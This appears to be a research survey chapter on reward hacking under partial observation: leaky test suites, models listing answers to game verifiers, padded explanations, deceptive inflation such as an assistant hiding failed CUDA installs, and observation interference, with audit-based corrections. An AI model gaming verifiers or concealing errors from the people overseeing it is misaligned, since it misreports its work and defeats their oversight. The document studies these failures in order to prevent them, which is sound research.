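Programs that give the same outputs on the n tested inputs are in one class, whatever they do on other inputs. Suppose a program must check whether a number from 0 to 255 is prime. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to assign yes or no to these inputs. Three tests fix three of the answers, which leaves 2²⁵³ assignments that pass, only one of them correct. Most are assignments no one would write, but some are natural mistakes. For example, a program that returns yes for 2 and every odd number above 1 passes tests on 3, 8 and 13 but wrongly returns yes for 9.

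Testing a program on a new input works like adding a sensor, but is much easier than adding a camera to a robot's setup. A designer can rerun a stored program on as many new inputs as needed, but can't take new readings of a robot's episode after it ends.

When a correct and an incorrect program give the same test outputs, the failure to tell them apart counts as loss in the sensor. The verifier also has the programs' text, which does differ, so one could instead say that the score ignores the text. But no general procedure can decide from the text alone whether two programs always give the same outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out a cruder gap in some verifiers, which accept printed text as evidence that a program is correct.

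### Three tests against a hundred

Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how much a small test suite matters in training. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems. The reward came from the problems' original tests, about three per problem, in half of the runs and from a newer set with about 105 generated tests per problem in the other half. Everything else was the same.

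Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and noted which problems had programs that passed the small suite but failed the large one. During training on the small suite, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs for these problems failed the large suite, compared with 2.1 percent for the other problems. Not all of the failing programs were wrong, because some of the added tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases and found that about 48 percent were incorrect programs.

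The small suite gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but training on it did little measurable damage. On problems outside the training set, the models trained on the large suite scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the small one, and Zhang's analysis puts the likely upper limit of that lead at 0.75. Programs that failed the large suite made up 14.5 percent of the rewarded programs early in training and 15.2 percent late in training. The untrained model had already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Two other small models gave similar results, though in one of them the share of rewarded programs that failed the large suite fell.

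This resembles the exponential tilt, under which behaviors with equal reward keep their ratio, although Zhang's training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and gave a wrong program that passed the small test suite the same credit as a correct one. In about 12 percent of the groups with a passing program, every program that passed the small suite failed the large one, so only wrong programs got credit. Wrong programs that passed the small suite still did not become more common within 400 training steps. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

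The mistakes that Zhang found look like honest attempts, with no sign of programs written to trick the tests. In its coding experiments, *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a program as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. It uses this narrow definition because a program can also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones through an ordinary error, though the reward is the same in both cases.

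### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports a case in which training did spread a shortcut. Each task describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one, without explaining the labels. As with a test suite, the difference between the rule and the list is lost in the readings, because both give the same labels for every train the verifier checks.

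To tell real rules from lists of names, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and changed nothing else. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of the old names fails. They tried this on 1,000 tasks with models that had already finished training. GPT-5 nano used a shortcut on 368 tasks, including 184 of the hardest 250, where it found a real rule for only 3 percent. The larger GPT-5 used one on 4 tasks. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 32 at the middle one and over 80 at the highest. Some answers contained a list disguised as a rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars.

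Models that were not trained on automatically checked answers, such as GPT-4o, used no shortcuts. This is weak evidence that such training causes shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Two versions of the open model OLMo-3 were trained on automatically checked answers and also used no shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks, rewarding one with the original verifier and the other with a verifier that used the renamed trains. For the first copy, the scores from the two verifiers agreed until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept rising while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the second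 copy, the two scores stayed together throughout.

Changing the check prevented the shortcut here, whereas using a hundred tests instead of three made almost no difference to what Zhang's models learned. One likely reason is that the list is a single strategy that earns reward on every task. Each wrong program in Zhang's study was specific to one problem, so reinforcing one did little to make the others more likely.

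Renaming does not always distinguish a list from a rule. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its features, without using names. That list would still work after the renaming as long as no westbound train had the same features, but it could fail on new trains that follow the same rule.

### A score that rewards padding

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), the readings contained all the relevant information, but the scoring formula lost it. A language model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute exactly which features had determined each decision. The true score rewarded an explanation for citing those features and no others.

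They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this exact score and on seven flawed versions of it. Before training, the model's explanations had a true score of 0.731. The table gives the true score after 150 training steps, with two numbers where they did two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
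| Share of the relevant features cited | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with 15% of citations misread at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score, with some similar features merged | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Exact score, with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact score, with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 |

The second and third rewards don't penalize citing irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. In the two runs on the second reward, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others. The cited features are enough to determine the decision, so the flawed reward is 1. But only 3/8 of the cited features are relevant, and the true score is the harmonic mean of this precision and the share of relevant features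 cited, which is 2 × (3/8 × 1)/(3/8 + 1) ≈ 0.55. In the first of these runs, the trained model's explanations scored 0.940 on the flawed reward on new cases, but their true score was 0.667.

The reward for a correct decision failed differently. Almost every explanation already stated the right decision, so nearly all earned full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, every attempt in the group had the same score, so the training method had nothing to reinforce. The quality of the explanations declined slightly.

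Two of the flaws, random misreading and the merging of similar features, affected the readings. Random misreading caused about as much damage as the rewards that encouraged padding, but it did not lead to padding. Merging similar features did little harm in one run and moderate harm in the other. With the missing access rule, the verifier was wrong about some decisions but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training worked about as well as with the exact score.

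Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and various training settings. The reward for sufficient features lowered the final true score in all ten comparisons with the exact reward, and in seven of them by more than twice the standard error. But the drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and they could not explain the difference. In one case, the drop depended on how well the model could do the task beforehand. After brief initial training, the second model's final score fell by only 0.017, which could be chance. After longer initial training, which raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the same flawed reward lowered its final score by 0.087.

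## Does it help if the judge knows that the view is incomplete?

Several of the video judges described above treated an unclear view as evidence of success. A person who knows that a camera can mislead might discount such a view instead. Lang and colleagues model a person like this. After seeing a sequence of readings y, the person assigns a probability B(τ | y) to each behavior τ that might lie behind it, and scores y by the expected true value:

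v(y) = Σ_τ B(τ | y) u(τ).

Under Boltzmann choice, the person offered y and y′ picks y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(v(y) − v(y′)))). The person usually picks the option with the higher score v, and makes fewer mistakes when the gap between the scores is wider or β is larger.

Ordinary preference training assumes that the person saw everything, so it gives each behavior τ the score of the readings it produced. This score, v(O(τ)), is the *apparent value* of τ. If the states fully determine the readings, training the policy maximizes the average apparent value V(π) instead of the average true value U(π).

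If the person knew the policy and reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, and the two averages would be equal. But someone who knew the policy that well could rate it without the readings. In the rest of the model, the person's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the policy.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a behavior is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for their averages under a policy π. Then

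E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = V(π) − U(π).

Lang and colleagues compare each policy with a truly optimal one, π*. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than those of π*. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and true value are both lower than those of π*. An overjustifying policy gives up task performance to correct the person's low opinion of it.

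Let π̂ be a policy that maximizes apparent value. Their theorem assumes that the states fully determine the readings, that π̂ is not truly optimal, and that π* does not maximize apparent value. Under these assumptions, π̂ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because π̂ has a higher V and a lower U than π*, so V − U, which equals E⁺ − E⁻ by the equation above, is higher for π̂. That requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

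Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave household examples of both in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. A child who keeps carrying the broom past parents watching television is overjustifying, because the detour slows the cleaning and annoys the parents.

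The definition of deceptive inflation does not require intent. Emmons says this is deliberate, so that it covers policies that arrive at misleading behavior by trial and error. Comparing a policy with the best policy, π*, keeps the definition from covering too much. A policy that does nothing leaves a person less informed than one that reads out the phone book, but few people would call doing nothing deception. Filan points out the drawback that if π* happens to keep the person unusually well informed, a policy that informs the person less can count as deceptive.

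### When hiding an error pays

In the software example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward and installing CUDA adds another 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The assistant can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with error messages suppressed. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the person dislikes this.

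A successful installation prints the same message in either case. If the log has no message about CUDA, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. Let h be the probability the person gives to a hidden failure. The apparent value of the quiet log is

(1 − h) × 1 + h(1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding failures therefore looks better than showing them when 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means

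h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, hiding increases the reward unless the person is more than 83 percent sure that an installation with a quiet log failed. The table shows the averages when half of all installations succeed.

| After the drivers | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

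At h = 0.5, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. At h = 0.9, it selects the best policy. The threshold between the two is so high because a hidden failure is only one point worse than a visible one, while a log that is quiet for an innocent reason is five points better. If the person minded concealment more, with r = 5, the threshold would fall to h = 0.5.

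Suspicion can also cause overjustification, in which training favors a worse action because it shows the judge that the assistant hid nothing. Suppose that only one installation in ten succeeds. Stopping is then best, with a true value of 1 against −2.5 for trying CUDA with errors shown. But at h = 0.9, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4, so training favors attempting the installation even though it will probably fail.

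No level of suspicion from the judge fixes this case. When the installation fails, an assistant that hides errors produces the same log as one that stops, and when the installation succeeds, it produces a better one. Hiding errors therefore looks better overall, and training never favors stopping.

### What the choices reveal when the learner knows the beliefs

Suppose now that the learner, the program that estimates the reward, is given B and also the full states, which a simulator might provide. The estimated reward can then depend on the state, so behaviors with the same readings no longer have to earn the same reward. But the person's choices still depend only on the readings, and more than one assignment of values may fit those choices.

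Noise by itself need not be a problem. Suppose a reading identifies which of two outcomes occurred, a or b, and is right two times in three. The person knows this and considers the outcomes equally likely beforehand. If the person scores the reading "a" at 0 and the reading "b" at 1, the learner can solve

(2/3)u(a) + (1/3)u(b) = 0 and (1/3)u(a) + (2/3)u(b) = 1,

which gives u(a) = −1 and u(b) = 2. (Choices reveal only differences in score, so the learner recovers these values up to an added constant.) When two outcomes always give the same reading, however, there is one equation for two unknowns.

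In general, B is a matrix with a row for each sequence of readings and a column for each behavior, and the value function u gives the scores v = Bu. Another value function u + d gives the same scores if Bd = 0, which means that for every sequence of readings, d averages to zero over what the person believes happened. The set of all such d is the kernel of B, written ker B. A learner can therefore raise its estimate for one behavior and lower it by a balancing amount for another with the same readings, without contradicting any choice. If the states fully determine the readings and at least two behaviors share readings, the kernel always contains some nonzero d.

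The second restriction is that a behavior's value is a sum over the states it passes through. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward R on states into totals for behaviors:

(ΓR)(τ) = Σ_t γᵗR(s_t).

The discount factor γ gives less weight to later states when it is below 1. In the two software examples it is 1. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of all value functions that come from some reward on states. Both u and u + d belong to it, so d does too. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine u up to an added constant and any member of

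ker B ∩ im Γ.

They call this set the *ambiguity*. It can be smaller than the kernel because the same state may occur in many behaviors. If a state occurs in one behavior with an unclear log and in others with clear logs, the clear logs can be enough to infer its reward.

### Why one example is solvable and the other is not

In their second example, an assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it visibly fails. Normal logging prints only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. A verbose option logs success, but it subtracts 1 because the person would rather not see the long output.

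Let q be the person's belief that a quiet log means NumPy is installed, and suppose that half of all installations succeed. Normal logging is best, but ordinary training never selects it. Stopping always produces the quiet log, while installing with normal logging produces it half the time and a visible failure otherwise. Training selects stopping (deceptive inflation) if q is above 0.3 and verbose logging (overjustification) if q is below 0.3.

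A learner that knows q can solve this example. All behaviors last equally long, since an assistant that stops stays in a final state, and their values satisfy

u(Python, then stop) = u(Python, then failed NumPy) + u(stop at once) − u(failed NumPy at once).

This holds because the first and last behaviors together pass through the same states as the middle two. Each of the three behaviors on the right has its own log, so we can work out the value of stopping after Python from the choices. The quiet log scores 5q more than that, and dividing by q gives the correct 5 for a silent success, so ambiguity remains only if q is zero.

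The CUDA example has no such equation for its two kinds of success, with and without suppressed errors. They print the same message, and the states that distinguish them appear in no other behavior. Each has a true total value of 11. If the person considers them equally likely, the learner could instead assign 21 to success with suppression and 1 to success without it. The average is still 11, so the probability of each of the person's choices is unchanged, but a policy trained on these values would suppress errors. An audit that showed the person which kind of success had occurred could separate the two values.

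Lang and colleagues trained both kinds of learner on these examples. They used the exact choice probabilities of a simulated person and set the penalties for hidden failures and verbose output to 1 each.

| Task and chance of success | Person's belief about a quiet log | Best policy | Ordinary learner | Learner that knows B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Show errors | Hide errors | Hide errors |
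| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Show errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Normal logging | Stop | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Normal logging | Verbose logging | Normal logging |

The learner that knew B found the best policy in three of the four cases, while the ordinary learner found it in none. The authors attribute the success in the second row to luck, because ambiguity remains there and a harmful value function would have fitted the choices equally well. The experiment confirms the algebra for the NumPy task, but it involved no real people and no errors in the assumed beliefs.

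Giving the learner B can also make its choices worse. Suppose two options share a reading and are both worth 0, while a third has its own reading and is worth 1. Ordinary training picks the third. If B says the person considers the first two equally likely, a learner given B might value them at 5 and −5, which fits the person's choices because the average is still 0, and then pick the first. Any multiple of these errors also fits, so they have no upper limit. The learner could plan for the worst value function that fits, but only if the designer first limits how large the values can be.

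### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

In practice a learner would know B only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited harm if the ambiguity is zero. Let B_Γ be B restricted to im Γ, and suppose the assumed matrix differs from B by at most ρ in norm, a measure of a matrix's size. If ρ is small enough, the learned values ũ satisfy

‖ũ − u‖ ≤ ρ‖u‖ × XY(12XY² + 1),

where X is the norm of (B_ΓᵀB_Γ)⁻¹ and Y is the norm of B_Γ. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's average value, so a policy that is best by ũ loses at most twice that amount.

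The bound is weak when X is large, which happens when B nearly erases some difference in value. In the NumPy example, suppose q is really 0.1, so the quiet log scores only 0.5 more than stopping. A learner that assumes q = 0.2 values a silent success at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 instead of 5. A verbose success is worth 4, so the learner wrongly chooses verbose logging, as it would for any assumed q above 0.125. If q is really 0.9, the quiet log scores 4.5 more than stopping. The learner then values a silent success at 4.5 or more whatever q it assumes, and chooses correctly. In this example, the accuracy of the assumed q matters most when the person gives the true explanation little weight.

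### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person thinks in terms of features, such as whether a hand holds a ball, rather than in probabilities over complete histories of the world, which people rarely hold. Each behavior has a true strength for each feature, and the person forms beliefs about these strengths from a clip. The behavior's true value is a weighted sum of the true strengths, and the person's rating applies the same weights to the believed strengths. The learner knows both sets of strengths and has to find the weights.

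If a person mistakes a hover for a grasp and rates it highly, such a learner credits the rating to holding the ball. It has the information that the hovering hand held nothing, so it gives the hover no credit for a grasp.

This correction requires clips that separate the weights. Suppose the features are "ball held" and "hand in front of the ball", and the person believes that every clip shows either both or neither. The ratings then determine only the sum of the two weights. A real hover has the second feature without the first, so its value stays unknown. One clip of a hover that the person recognizes as a hover would determine that value. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true feature strengths of every behavior are a linear combination of the feature strengths that the person believes are in the clips. If the learner has no other information about the weights,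 this condition is also necessary. The clips can include scenes simulated for this purpose.

The learner still needs a model of the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that an inexact model can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models, but leave testing to future work.

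### Choices that follow another rule

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann choice is unrealistic, but they expect real choices to cause problems at least as bad. They also show that ordinary training can still fail under any other rule of choice. Suppose a firm grip is worth 2, a loose grip 1 and a visible failure 0. The two grips look the same, but an attempt at a firm grip visibly fails one time in ten. Attempting a firm grip is still best, with an average value of 1.8. If the image of a grip scores higher than the image of a failure, training favors the loose grip, which never fails. If the image of a failure scores higher, training favors failure. At best, the images score the same and all three options tie.

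People's choices also depend on beliefs that B leaves out. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Each group had 46 people in the final analysis. The group that saw the crash favored cautious driving more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only the answers people were extremely confident about, and neither group differed reliably from the third.

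The two groups apparently disagreed about how well the car would drive later, although nothing in the videos they compared was hidden. A learner that models only beliefs about hidden states would wrongly attribute this disagreement to a difference in values. Dandekar and colleagues found that, in a simulated grid with cliffs, training usually worked best when the judge assumed the right amount of random error in the agent's movements.

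### When the assistant can change the readings

Lang and colleagues also assume that the readings depend only on the state, not directly on the assistant's actions. This leaves out, for example, an assistant that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) lets actions affect readings directly. In its model, a person and an assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, and each may observe only part of the world. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes one action when another would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative reading. One reading is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise, without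 knowing the state.

Even an assistant that shares the person's goal can have reasons to interfere with what the person sees. Interference may be its only way to pass on what it knows. For example, it could blank a display as a warning, and a person who knows this habit might learn more from the blank than from the display. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids interference if interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy instead of action by action. The assistant may also limit what the person sees to learn the person's preferences from the resulting choice. This reason disappears if the person can state those preferences.

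The third reason comes from Boltzmann choice. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and β = 1. A person who knows the gap picks the wrong option 27 percent of the time when it is 1 and almost never when it is 9, and loses about 0.14 on average. A person who doesn't know the gap acts on its average of 5, picks the wrong option 0.7 percent of the time, and loses about 0.03 on average. An assistant that hides the gap therefore improves the result.

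If the person knows the assistant's policy, interference makes their beliefs less certain but leaves them calibrated, so events they consider 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. A person who compares clips during training seldom knows the policy. A designer can bring such readings back into Lang and colleagues' model by counting each message as part of the state, as the CUDA example treats a hidden failure as a separate state. But every added state has an unknown reward, which the person's choices may not determine.

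## Can more data from the same sensors reveal the difference?

Suppose one hypothesis is that every video of an apparent grasp shows a real grasp, and another is that a tenth of them show hovers that produce identical images. Any given record of training is equally likely under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each, which is 1 here, so odds of 3 to 1 before training are still 3 to 1 after a million episodes.

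Any test that uses only the record picks the first hypothesis with the same probability, a, whichever hypothesis is true. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − a when the first is true and a when the second is true. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues apply this argument to language models trained on a verifier's verdicts. As before, the reward R is 1 for an accepted response and 0 otherwise, and the verifier accepts every correct response. Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Then c ≤ R, so every rejected response is incorrect, but any combination of the accepted responses could be correct. The training record already contains every prompt, response and verdict, and the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, so better logging would not change the results.

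Their first result is that an alarm based on the training record goes off as often when there are no hacks as when there are some. Suppose two training runs start from the same model with the same random choices. One uses the assignment c = R, under which there are no hacks, and the other uses c₁, under which some accepted responses are hacks. Both runs sample the same first response, receive the same verdict and make the same update, so their records are identical after one step and, by induction, after every step.

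A designer who knows that hacks exist still cannot identify them. The assignment c₂ = R − c₁ swaps the correct responses with the hacks and produces the same record as c₁. Any guess about an accepted response is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 1/2. Arunkumar and colleagues measured a case of this in their access-control task, where a verifier that checked only the decision chose wrongly between faithful and unfaithful explanations 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

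The third result is about *selective control*, which means making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. Any update that achieves this under c₁ makes correct responses less likely under c₂, so no training rule that uses only the record can guarantee selective control under both.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 70 percent of the time and with B 30 percent of the time. Exactly one answer is correct, but the verifier accepts both, so every attempt earns a reward of 1. The designer adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model that gives each answer half the time. The penalty pulls A back toward 50 percent, which reduces hacks if B is correct and increases them if A is correct. The penalty can still limit how far the probability of hacks moves from the reference model's. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference is K, the two probabilities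 differ by at most √(K/2), so K = 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

These results rule out guarantees that hold for every assignment, but a method may still work on a particular task. For example, the record includes the text of each response, so a programmer who knows what a prime number is can see that a program wrongly accepts 9 as prime. Knowing what a prime number is excludes some assignments, but that knowledge comes from outside the record.

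### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a related theorem about agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward in any way. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every possible world has a mirror world with the same observed rewards, where a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead.

A policy behaves identically in both worlds, so if it collects a total true reward of g over t steps in the first, it collects t − g in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the first world. The policy's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, is M − g in the first world. In the mirror world the best total is t − m, so the regret is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. If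 we take the first world to be the one with the largest M − m, which is the largest regret possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of that maximum.

In one example, a household robot gets full reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. From the observed rewards alone, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is wrong. Suppose it has 100 steps, and one of these activities is truly worth 1 per step while the other is worth 0. Showering the whole time could miss all 100 units of available reward, while splitting the time equally misses 50 whichever activity is the valuable one.

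The difficulty is that the robot learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. In the simplest case there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the information the robot receives is corrupt in at most one of them:

| What the robot can observe | In state 1 | In state 2 | Possible true rewards |
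|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current state's reward | State 1: 0 | State 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Both states' rewards | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require corruption in both states. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. In the latter case, the correct observations always form a majority. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. But this works only if the corruption depends on where the robot is, because a person who is mistaken about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room.

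### When feedback determines the better action

The theory of partial monitoring gives an exact condition for when feedback is enough to choose between actions. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game with T rounds. In each round, a learner picks an action, the environment picks an outcome, and the learner receives a feedback symbol. The learner knows the loss and symbol for every combination of action and outcome, but never observes the outcome or the loss directly. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

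Each pair of an action and a symbol has a *signal row*, with a 1 for every outcome that produces the symbol under that action and a 0 for every other outcome. The learner can estimate how often each action produces each symbol, and therefore the average of any linear combination of signal rows. Let ℓᵢ be the list of losses for action i, one for each outcome. The learner can estimate the difference in average loss between actions i and j exactly when ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ is a linear combination of the signal rows of all the actions. A game is *globally observable* if this holds for every pair of actions.

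The condition is necessary for the same reason as before. If ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ is not such a combination, some vector v is perpendicular to every signal row but not to ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ. At outcome frequencies where the two actions are equally good, adding a small multiple of v makes one action better and subtracting it makes the other better, without changing how often any symbol appears.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, give the example of a spam filter that can say it does not know:

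| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it spam | 0 | 1 | Same symbol either way |
| Call it genuine | 1 | 0 | Same symbol either way |
| Say "don't know" | c | c | Reveals which it was |

The first two actions are guesses, and their losses differ by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Their only signal row is (1, 1), and every multiple of it has two equal entries, so guessing never shows which guess is better. The third action works like an audit that incurs a loss of c, and it adds the signal rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). These rows reveal which guess is better because they combine to give the loss difference, (−1, 1) = −(1, 0) + (0, 1).

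Regret in any finite game grows in one of four ways. Bartók and colleagues proved this for most games, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Type of game | Growth of regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 0 < c ≤ 1/2 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | c > 1/2 |
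| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | No third action |

The threshold is 1/2 because a guess has an average loss of 1/2 when spam and genuine mail are equally likely. If "don't know" has a smaller loss than that, it is the best action when the learner is most uncertain, so using it then adds no extra loss. If its loss is larger, the better guess always has a lower average loss. Using "don't know" m times lets the learner estimate the share of spam to within about 1/√m, so a wrong choice in the remaining rounds may add a loss of about T/√m. The m uses also add a loss proportional to m, and the total is smallest when m is about T^(2/3).

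A game can be hopeless even when the feedback reveals most outcomes. In an example from Bartók and colleagues, the losses for six outcomes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for the first action and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for the second. The feedback identifies the first four outcomes but gives the last two the same symbol. The second action is better in both of those, but by different amounts, and the learner needs to know the amount to choose the better action overall. If outcome 1 occurs 40 percent of the time and the shared symbol 60 percent, the first action is better by 0.2 on average when the symbol always means outcome 5, and the second is better by 1 when it always means outcome 6.

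The same problem occurs in tasks with many steps. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task solvable if one policy is optimal for every reward function the agent cannot distinguish from the true one. For unsolvable tasks, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent assume that every reward it can never observe is as low as possible. This applies the same caution as scoring each class of indistinguishable behaviors by its worst member.

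### Using audits during training

An audit reveals whether one accepted response is correct, and so excludes every assignment that labels it differently. Moya and colleagues use audits in a method called *projected audit correction*. As before, the probability of acceptance, p, is the sum of p_G for correct responses and p_H for hacks. Let g be the gradient of p and h the gradient of p_H with respect to the model's parameters θ. Moving against h makes hacks less likely, but may also make correct responses less likely because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves

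h⊥ = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g,

and changes the parameters at the rate

dθ/dt = g − λh⊥,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Since g·h⊥ = 0, acceptance still grows at the rate ‖g‖², as it would without the correction. The probability of hacks changes at the rate

dp_H/dt = g·h − λ‖h⊥‖².

The correction doesn't change the growth of p, so it adds to p_G exactly what it takes from p_H. It achieves selective control when λ‖h⊥‖² > g·h. In the example with answers A and B, the verifier accepts everything, so g = 0 and the correction moves probability from the wrong answer to the right one.

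Moya and colleagues also bound the hacked share q = p_H/p. Suppose that the reward alone raises log(p_H/p_G) at a rate of at most D, and that ‖h⊥‖²/p ≥ κq for some positive κ throughout training. Then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The first term is what remains of the initial share, and the second comes from the reward continuing to favor hacks. The theorem assumes exact gradients, correct audits and an audit set that covers every hack the model might produce. If audits are random, dividing each discovered hack's contribution by its probability of being audited gives an estimate of h that is correct on average but noisy when audits are rare.

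They tested the method on a small language model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair, so 1,024 answers passed for each prompt, though only one was correct. Each prompt also included a wrong answer that the model could copy, and its last pair was right. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
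|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, every accepted response audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted responses took 72 audits per run instead of about 293. Projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness after 5 of the 20 training rounds was 85.0 percent with projection and 65.6 percent without it. A few audits probably had a large effect because the prompts offered one easy hack, copying, so discouraging it on one prompt also discouraged it on others.

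Random audits can also fail. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems where it could supply its own test function, which the verifier then ran. They audited at most a third of accepted responses and scored any hack they caught below an ordinary failure. About 24 percent of responses were hacks at the start. With random audits, that share rose to between 36 and 56 percent late in training. When the audits started with the problems that had the fewest accepted attempts, hacks fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, with about half as many audits.

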